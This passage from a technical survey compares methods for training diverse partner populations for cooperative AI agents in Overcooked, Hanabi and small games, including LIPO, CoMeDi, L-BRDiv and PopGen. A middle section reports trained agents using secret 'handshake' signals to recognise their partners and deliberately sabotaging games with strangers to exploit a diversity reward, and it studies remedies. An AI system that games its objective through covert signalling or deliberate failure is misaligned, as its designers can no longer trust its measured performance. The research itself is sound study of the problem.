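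Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the cooperator recognizes a partner's skill, rather than its convention, by comparing the cooperator's actions in the same state when its partner was an early, middle or late training snapshot. In one Coordination Ring state, the cooperator holds an onion, the upper pot has two onions and the right-hand pot has one. With a well-trained partner, it tends to use the nearer right-hand pot and leave the partner to finish filling it. With a less trained partner, it tends to go to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

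Such differences were significantly larger than chance for all eight CECP cooperators in all five layouts. The cooperator had therefore learned something about its partner's skill that couldn't be read from the current state. Its estimates also loosely matched human players' self-reported experience with Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues note that the cooperator captures broad skill better than a particular partner's intentions. The same test could show whether a cooperator trained with MEP or E3T recognises a partner's convention.

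### Finding out which conventions a partner supports

A cooperator that recognises and follows its partner's convention may still settle for a poor one. A person who starts with a slow routine, for example, might be willing to change. ConventionPlay trains a cooperator to find out whether its partner will change, by adding training partners that can adapt to some conventions but not all.

The method first trains many self-play agents, pairs them with one another, and groups those that score similarly with the same partners. Two agents that differ only in behavior that doesn't affect their scores should end up in the same group. The method then trains a set of adaptive partners, each with agents from at least two groups but not all. The final cooperator trains with both the fixed self-play agents and the adaptive partners, and gets no advance information about which kind it has.

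Grouping also makes it possible to correct an uneven population. In a matrix game where some conventions are much harder to discover than others, Sriraman and colleagues picked a convention first and then a partner that followed it, so that common conventions no longer dominated training. This raised the cooperator's return by up to 40 percent when its test partners were spread evenly over the conventions. MEP's prioritised sampling is based on difficulty, so it doesn't distinguish a partner that follows a rare convention from a beginner.

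The next table shows scores for the harder case where every convention has a different value. ConventionPlay's results are for its better way of grouping agents. The highest possible score is below 100 because many partners don't support the best convention.

| Task and test partners | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, fixed | 37.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| Matrix game, adaptive | 24.0 | 46.3 | 52.6 |
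| Rendezvous, fixed | 56.5 | 38.2 | 60.6 |
| Rendezvous, adaptive | 53.7 | 43.7 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay, fixed | 38.9 | 3.1 | 44.7 |
| Task-Relay, adaptive | 14.5 | 1.2 | 53.7 |

MEP's cooperator did much better than Fictitious Co-Play's with adaptive partners in the matrix game, so following a partner's first choice at once isn't always an advantage. ConventionPlay's cooperator scored highest of the three with all the adaptive partners. When a fixed partner was committed to the least valuable convention in the matrix game, ConventionPlay's cooperator typically tried other actions for three to six rounds before following, while the cooperators from most other methods followed within one to three. These extra attempts slightly lower the score with a fixed partner but can raise it with an adaptive one.

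They matter most in Task-Relay, where two adaptive players can each wait for the other to commit to a method and never start building. ConventionPlay's cooperator is more willing to commit. However, the paper's test partners are all simulated and respond to probing according to their scripts or training. A person might take the same probing as a mistake, or start looking for a pattern in it.

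## Rewarding incompatibility or described behaviour instead

Entropy and divergence both measure how partners act. Another family of methods measures how well partners play with one another. If two policies act almost identically, each scores about as well with the other as with its own copy. Policies that score much worse together than with their own copies must therefore act differently, so a bonus for this incompatibility can't go to partners that act alike. A bonus for acting differently, however, can go to compatible partners, such as the two cooks who put an onion on the same counter with different button presses.

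Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies are not similar, and use this to justify measuring diversity by incompatibility. The contrapositive of the closeness bound that Zhao and colleagues prove for human partners gives the same result. If two policies score half as much together over 400 steps as one of them does with its own copy, some action probability must differ by at least 0.17 percent. That difference in behaviour is tiny, but it comes with a large loss of reward, which is what matters to a teammate.

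### Two objectives built on cross-play

Sarkar and colleagues derive the idea from a goal. Suppose a designer has a set $D$ of policies and scores it by how well its best member plays with each partner that might turn up. Adding a new policy $\pi_n$ raises that score by at least

$$p(\pi_n)\left[J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\max_{\pi\in D}J(\pi_n,\pi)\right],$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability that a future partner plays like $\pi_n$. The bracket is the new policy's self-play score minus its score with the most compatible policy already in the set. If an old policy already works well with the new one, the bracket is close to zero and the new policy adds little.

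LIPO trains on almost the same quantity. In the form that Loo and colleagues give, each policy maximises

$$J(\pi_j,\pi_j)-\lambda\max_{k\ne j}J(\pi_j,\pi_k),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on incompatibility. (They add up the cross-play scores for both seating orders, which only changes the scale of $\lambda$ when the seats are interchangeable.)

In BRDiv, Rahman and colleagues use each partner's best response in place of a copy. Let $C_{ij}$ be the return when partner $i$ plays with the best response to partner $j$. Up to the weighting of its terms, the objective is

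$$\sum_i C_{ii}+\alpha\sum_{i\ne j}\left[(C_{ii}-C_{ij})+(C_{ii}-C_{ji})\right].$$

In the eight-action game, where conventions A and B each have four harmless variants, LIPO separates the populations that JSD can't. The last column uses a weight of 0.5.

| Population | JSD | Self-play | Cross-play | LIPO objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) One fixed policy on A, one on B | 0.693 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
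| (b) Two noisy policies on A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (c) Two fixed variants of A | 0.693 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (d) One noisy policy on A, one on B | 0.693 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (e) Two policies random over all actions | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

JSD gives (a) and (c) the same value, while LIPO gives (a) twice the value of (c). Noise within a convention doesn't change LIPO's value. BRDiv also gives (a) a higher value, $2+4\alpha$ compared with 2 for (c).

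The cross-play penalty also makes the second convention easier to reach. Suppose the first policy always plays A and the second plays B with probability $p$. The second policy's objective is $p^2+(1-p)^2-\lambda(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ whenever $p$ is above $(2-\lambda)/4$. With a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.5$, the second policy learns to always play B if it starts by playing A less than 62.5 percent of the time. With MEP's entropy bonus, the cutoff was 51.1 percent at the largest weight Zhao and colleagues used for their final populations. The dip in the objective between the two conventions disappears only when the penalty weight reaches 2, and Sarkar and colleagues warn that too large a weight can make training unstable because the updates that raise self-play scores and those that lower cross-play scores cancel out.

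The Blind Bandits game tests the method when one set of conventions is much easier to find than another. Two players each move left or right three times without seeing each other's moves. The easier set, S, requires only that the first player start with left and the second player end with left. The other, G, requires one exact sequence of moves from each player. Random play reaches S a quarter of the time and G one time in 64.

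As a baseline, Sarkar and colleagues adapted ADAP, which rewards policies for a large KL divergence between their action probabilities. ADAP nearly always trained two policies that reached S by different moves. CoMeDi, their own cross-play method, trains policies one after another. With a weight of 1, the cross-play penalty cancels everything a second S policy earns in self-play, while a G policy keeps its full reward. CoMeDi's second policy consistently reached G. Sarkar and colleagues add that TrajeDi would never choose G, because only one trajectory leads to it.

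### Secret signals and sabotage

Rewarding agents for failing with other partners can lead them to fail on purpose. Sarkar and colleagues describe a "handshake", in which a cook starts the game by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of this cook recognises the signal and picks the plate up. Another partner leaves it there, and the first cook then sabotages the game. The handshake barely lowers the self-play score but brings the cross-play score close to zero, even if both teams would otherwise divide the work identically.

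A 20-round version of the eight-action game, in which players can also pass and score nothing, shows how well this is rewarded. The first policy always plays the first variant of A. The second can play B, play another variant of A, or open with that variant as a signal and then pass for the rest of the game if its partner opened differently.

| Second policy | Self-play | Cross-play | Objective at a weight of 0.5 |
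|---|---|---|---|
| Another variant of A | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Signals with a variant of A, passes if the signal fails | 20 | 1 | 19.5 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The saboteur earns almost as much as a real second convention. But a cooperator that opens with the saboteur's variant and then keeps playing A scores 20 with both training partners and never learns to play B.

*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* found the same behaviour in the card game. Agents trained to score well together and badly with others learned to identify their partner, and deliberately played unplayable cards when it was one of the others. The paper adds that cross-play scores can also be low without sabotage, because a brittle policy may fail at the slightest departure from self-play.

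Loo and colleagues measured sabotage directly. They took the task in which two agents meet at one of four landmarks and added a boundary that ends the episode when crossed, so an agent could ruin a game by leaving. They trained eight agents with each method and recorded how often cross-play games with earlier agents ended this way. On average, 59 percent did for LIPO and 9 percent for CoMeDi, which includes a remedy for handshakes. LIPO's second and third agents sabotaged every game, although there were still landmarks left to find. LIPO's agents also earned much less than CoMeDi's in self-play, so some of the failures may be due to poor play.

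### Taking away the information that sabotage needs

CoMeDi's remedy is mixed-play. The program picks a random time in the episode. Until then, it chooses each player's action from either the new policy or an existing one. Afterwards, the new policy plays with its own copy and earns normal rewards. The program trains only on this second part, so the new policy learns to play well from the muddled situations that a mixed team leaves behind. With $\pi^*$ as the most compatible earlier policy, training minimises

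$$-J(\pi_n,\pi_n)+\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)-\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $J_M$ is the return from the second part and $\beta$ its weight.

The policy can no longer infer from a failed signal that it should fail. In the 20-round game, three quarters of mixed-play episodes begin with a failed signal, and the saboteur then earns nothing in the rounds that count. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=1$, the objective becomes 29.5 for the B policy, 21.9 for the saboteur and 19.5 for the harmless variant. B now leads the saboteur by 7.6 points instead of half a point.

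But the saboteur still beats the harmless variant unless $\beta$ is above about 1.33. If there is no further convention to find, sabotage can remain the best choice. This may explain why, in the landmark task, which has only four landmarks, CoMeDi's first six agents never sabotaged a game, but the seventh did so in 17.5 percent of games and the eighth in 57 percent.

Setting $\beta$ too high also causes problems, as Sarkar and colleagues found in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces. On each of two turns, both must move one or two spaces, and they score when they land on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty. The first trained policy played much like a scripted player that breaks ties by going right. The table describes the second policy.

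| Mixed-play weight $\beta$ | Self-play (maximum 2) | Cross-play with first policy | Cross-play games where a player steps off | Score with left-biased script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0 | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0 | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0 | 1.232 |

The policy that sabotages games has the lowest cross-play score, below that of the best partner for the left-biased script. At a weight of 1, the second policy coordinated perfectly with the first in 24 percent of games. ADAP did reasonably well, with its second policy scoring 1.808 in self-play and 1.048 with the left-biased script. A bonus based on action probabilities can therefore find another convention in a game where most actions matter.

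Mixed-play works only if repeating the signal reduces reward. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that signals that don't reduce reward could let partners identify each other again at every step. A kitchen may offer such signals, since a cook waiting for soup can turn from one counter to another without losing any time. Partners could then recognize each other by the same harmless choices that inflate entropy and JSD.

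Loo and colleagues extend the remedy by starting simulated self-play from any state that cross-play reaches, instead of from one random point per episode. This cut sabotage in the landmark task to 1.1 percent. XPM-WM applies the same idea to Overcooked, but Loo and colleagues did not measure sabotage there, where it is harder to define.

Some of their Overcooked scores look suspicious. In Asymmetric Advantages, XPM-WM partners served 18.28 dishes in self-play and 0.83 with one another. The cooks in this layout work in separate areas and can't block each other. Eight policies could still be incompatible if each relied on its partner to do a different job, but it would be surprising to find eight ways of dividing the work that all fail when paired with one another. Sabotage or brittleness could also produce these scores.

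Lower cross-play scores between the partners didn't clearly produce a better cooperator either. Across the five kitchens, XPM-WM partners averaged 0.42 dishes when paired with one another, while CoMeDi partners averaged 2.80. Yet the cooperators trained with the XPM-WM, CoMeDi and LIPO populations all scored about the same with the 40 people in Loo and colleagues' study.

### Hiding the partner in Hanabi

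*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* proposes a different remedy, ADVERSITY, which uses the game's hidden cards. The method builds on off-belief learning, which tries to prevent arbitrary conventions. Suppose an agent happens to give a certain hint mostly when its partner holds a playable card. The partner plays the card, both earn a point, and the reward reinforces this use of the hint until it becomes a convention. Off-belief learning prevents this by replacing the hidden cards before it computes the reward. The new cards are drawn to fit what the player has seen, on the assumption that all earlier moves were random. The hint then helps only through what it literally says about the cards.

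ADVERSITY trains a new agent against an existing agent, the repulser. At every turn, the program chooses at random between two cases. In one, it treats the partner as the repulser, draws hidden cards as if the repulser had made all the earlier moves, and reverses the sign of the reward. In the other, it treats the partner as a copy of the new agent, draws the cards from the beliefs of an earlier stage of training, and leaves the reward unchanged. Because the program chooses again every turn, the agent can't infer from the game's history whether it should succeed or fail next.

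The paper reports several strong agents with different styles of play. But the method needs a game with turns, visible actions and hidden information, and a simulator that can redraw the hidden cards. Sarkar and colleagues point out that it wouldn't work in Overcooked. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so there is nothing hidden to redraw, and a mixed team can reach situations that could never arise in self-play.

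### CoMeDi's partners and real people

Sarkar and colleagues tested CoMeDi with 25 people recruited online. In each kitchen, each person played two 40-second games with each of four cooperators. Three cooperators had each trained with a population of eight, made by CoMeDi, CoMeDi without mixed-play, or ADAP. The fourth was an ordinary self-play agent. Sarkar and colleagues chose ADAP over TrajeDi because TrajeDi's shared cooperator pushes its partners to be compatible.

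| Cooperator | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi's lead in the ring is large and statistically significant. CoMeDi even beat an expert human player, who averaged 3.25 with a separate group of eight people. Participants complained that the ADAP and self-play agents often blocked them.

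The result doesn't isolate the effect of incompatibility, though, because the populations also differed in skill. In the ring, ADAP's partners scored from 0 to about 5 dishes in self-play, while CoMeDi's scored from 4.92 to 5.99. Sarkar and colleagues tried to tune ADAP's bonus to even out skill across its population, but failed. Mixed-play also gives partners practice in unusual situations, so the cooperator learns from partners that can recover from them. The gap between 2.48 and 3.68 could come from fewer handshakes, better recovery, or both.

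With a simulated partner trained on human data, CoMeDi's cooperator outscored ADAP's in all five standard kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, however, the self-play agent beat both, scoring 4.52 to CoMeDi's 2.94. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to a chance match between conventions.

They also checked whether people used the conventions CoMeDi had found, by training a classifier to match situations from the human games to the eight conventions. In the ring, 2,349 of 5,000 situations matched a convention with a probability above one half. Of these, 50 percent matched the first convention, 25 percent the third and 15 percent the eighth. Three conventions matched essentially none. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, which CoMeDi had learned by ordinary self-play before any penalty applied.

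In Cramped Room, by contrast, 16 people mostly followed the fifth convention, eight the second and one the sixth. The extra conventions were more useful there. The cooperator's moves also shaped these situations, so the figures don't show exactly how people would play with one another. But in both kitchens, nearly everyone favoured one of a few conventions.

This is the probability $p(\pi_n)$ in the earlier formula, which the training objective leaves out. A convention can be incompatible with all the others even if nobody uses it. Practising with such a convention uses up training time and may teach the cooperator to expect odd behaviour.

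### When duplicates score higher than full coverage

Rewarding low cross-play can also miss conventions that matter. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* points out that this happens when one convention does fairly well with the best response to another. Partners using these conventions then earn little reward for incompatibility, even though a teammate could do better by treating them differently.

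Suppose two players each pick one of four corners. They earn 10 if they meet in corner 1 or 2, and 8 if they meet in corner 3 or 4. They earn 6 if one picks from the first two corners and the other from the last two. They earn nothing for any other mismatch. Every corner is the best response to a partner who goes there, so a cooperator needs to know all four.

We can score a population of four partners by its total self-play return minus $\alpha$ times its total cross-play return. If two partners go to corner 1 and two to corner 2, the score is $40-40\alpha$. If each corner has one partner, it is $36-48\alpha$. The population with duplicates scores higher for any positive $\alpha$, and it also scores higher under BRDiv's objective. A cooperator trained with that population would earn 6 instead of 8 with a partner who goes to corner 3.

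The result depends on how the objective adds up cross-play scores. The LIPO formula above penalises each policy only for its most compatible partner. With this penalty, the totals become $40-40\lambda$ and $36-24\lambda$, so full coverage scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 0.25.

*Minimum Coverage Sets* starts from the best responses a cooperator needs to know. A coverage set contains a best response to every possible partner, and it is minimum if removing any member would leave some partner without one. The paper's method, L-BRDiv, estimates part of such a set by training partners and best responses together. It maximises the total return of the matched pairs while requiring each to beat the mixed pairs by at least a small margin $\tau$. In the four-corner game, duplicated partners break this condition because swapping their best responses doesn't change the return. A set with one partner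 per corner satisfies it for any $\tau$ up to 2.

The condition gives no extra reward for pushing cross-play below what the margin requires. L-BRDiv also adjusts the weights on its conditions during training, which leaves fewer settings to tune. The paper reports that L-BRDiv produced more robust cooperators than the earlier methods did, and across a broader range of two-player problems.

But a minimum coverage set covers every possible partner, including saboteurs. If one partner passes unless its teammate opens with the second variant of A, and another passes unless its teammate opens with the third, they need different best responses and so count as strategically distinct, even though no person would play like either. Any measure based only on returns has this problem, because it can detect whether a difference matters to a teammate but not whether that difference is likely to occur.

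### Describing partners in words

Some designers now describe the partners they want in words, on the theory that a language model can suggest how people might play a game. SemDiv (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model for one behaviour at a time, showing it the previous ones. According to Teiletche and colleagues, the model then writes a reward function for each behaviour, and reinforcement learning trains a partner on that reward.

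Their own method, PopGen, released in October 2026, has two stages. In the first, a language model reads a description of the game and proposes many more behaviours than the designers need, with an estimated probability for each. For Overcooked, one behaviour is an "onion-to-pot master". The model then selects the best candidates. To measure diversity, the program turns each description into a vector $e_k$ of length 1 that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between vectors over all pairs:

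$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{k<\ell}\sqrt{2(1-e_k^{\top}e_\ell)}.$$

Varied nonsense would also score well on this measure. Teiletche and colleagues therefore have another language model give each description three scores from 0 to 5, for realism, relevance to the game and specificity. Over sets of 30 behaviours, PopGen scored 12.74 out of 15. Its descriptions were 30 percent more diverse than SemDiv's but about 6 percent lower in quality.

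In the second stage, the model writes each partner as a short computer program. The partner plays several games, and a model that can read images judges whether its play fits the description. A third model suggests corrections, and the process repeats until the partner fits well enough or the attempts run out. Adherence, the share of games that fit the description, averaged 0.66 for the programs and 0.43 for partners trained on rewards written from the same descriptions. In Overcooked, the figures were 0.63 and 0.41. Cooperators trained with the programs also scored higher in all four games tested.

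Even the better method failed to produce the described behaviour in about a third of games. The same language model wrote the programs and judged them, which could make the adherence figures too high.

Teiletche and colleagues tested each cooperator with scripted partners it hadn't met in training. The next table shows what the cooperators did in Overcooked, averaged over four of these partners, and how they scored with their worst partner. The two middle columns give shares of all the subtasks the cooperator completed.

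| Training population | Putting onions in pots | Taking soup from pots | Reward with worst partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 26% | 27% | 31.2 ± 44.6 |
| CoMeDi | 68% | 6% | 11.2 ± 0.5 |
| MEP | 9% | 52% | 2.3 ± 3.7 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0% | 62% | 0 ± 0 |
| Self-play | 0% | 56% | 0 ± 0 |

PopGen's cooperator spread its work almost evenly across jobs and adapted to its partner. It served when the partner fetched onions and cooked when the partner took the dish. The self-play and Fictitious Co-Play populations mostly fetched onions, so their cooperators had hardly any reason to learn that job. MEP's cooperator was similarly lopsided, which suggests that its partners also left it little practice fetching onions.

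The worst-partner result is less secure than the averages make it look. The deviation of 44.6 comes from only five runs. If rewards can't be negative, one run must have scored at least 96 and the other four must have averaged at most 15, not far above CoMeDi's 11.2. In the landmark task, PopGen and CoMeDi nearly tied on this measure, at 1.41 and 1.40.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the variety itself helps. Teiletche and colleagues trained Overcooked cooperators with pools of eight partners that contained between one and eight different behaviours, with copies filling the remaining places. With one or two behaviours, every cooperator scored around zero with at least one test partner. The worst score rose sharply from three behaviours upwards. Measured diversity levelled off at about four behaviours, and most of the gain in average reward had come by then.

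These tests favour partners that someone can describe in a sentence. The researchers wrote the test scripts without language models and kept them out of PopGen's prompts, but the scripts are still distinct, describable roles. Real players may differ in ways that are harder to put into words, such as exactly when they give way in a corridor. Teiletche and colleagues didn't test with people and say a human study is still necessary.

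Policies can also have different descriptions without needing different teammates. The descriptions of a cook who "paces between the counters" and one who "waits patiently by the pot" would be far apart in meaning, but if both cooks serve the soup on time and stay out of the way, the same best response works for both. Like JSD, distance between descriptions can therefore reward irrelevant differences, although these are differences a person would notice.

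### What each measure rewards

| Measure | What it rewards | How partners can satisfy it without useful variety |
|---|---|---|
| Population entropy (MEP) | Actions spread widely across the population | Press buttons at random |
| Trajectory divergence (TrajeDi) | Actions that reveal which partner is playing | Each keep a harmless habit |
| Low cross-play (LIPO, BRDiv) | Doing badly outside one's own team | Sabotage strangers, or fail in unfamiliar situations |
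| Low cross-play with mixed-play (CoMeDi) | Incompatibility that survives interruptions | Repeat free signals, or follow conventions nobody uses |
| A minimum gap between pairs (L-BRDiv) | A separate best response for each partner | Demand arbitrary passwords |
| Distance between descriptions (PopGen) | Behaviours that differ in meaning | Do the same job in different styles |

These methods also differ in how much computation they need. MEP only needs the action probabilities of its existing policies, while cross-play methods need extra games. According to Loo and colleagues, a LIPO policy must play with every other member of the population at each training step, so the total number of games grows faster than the population. XPM-WM avoids much of this extra play by simulating games. PopGen does not train its partners, but it depends on a language model that can both propose the right behaviours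 and write programs that carry them out.
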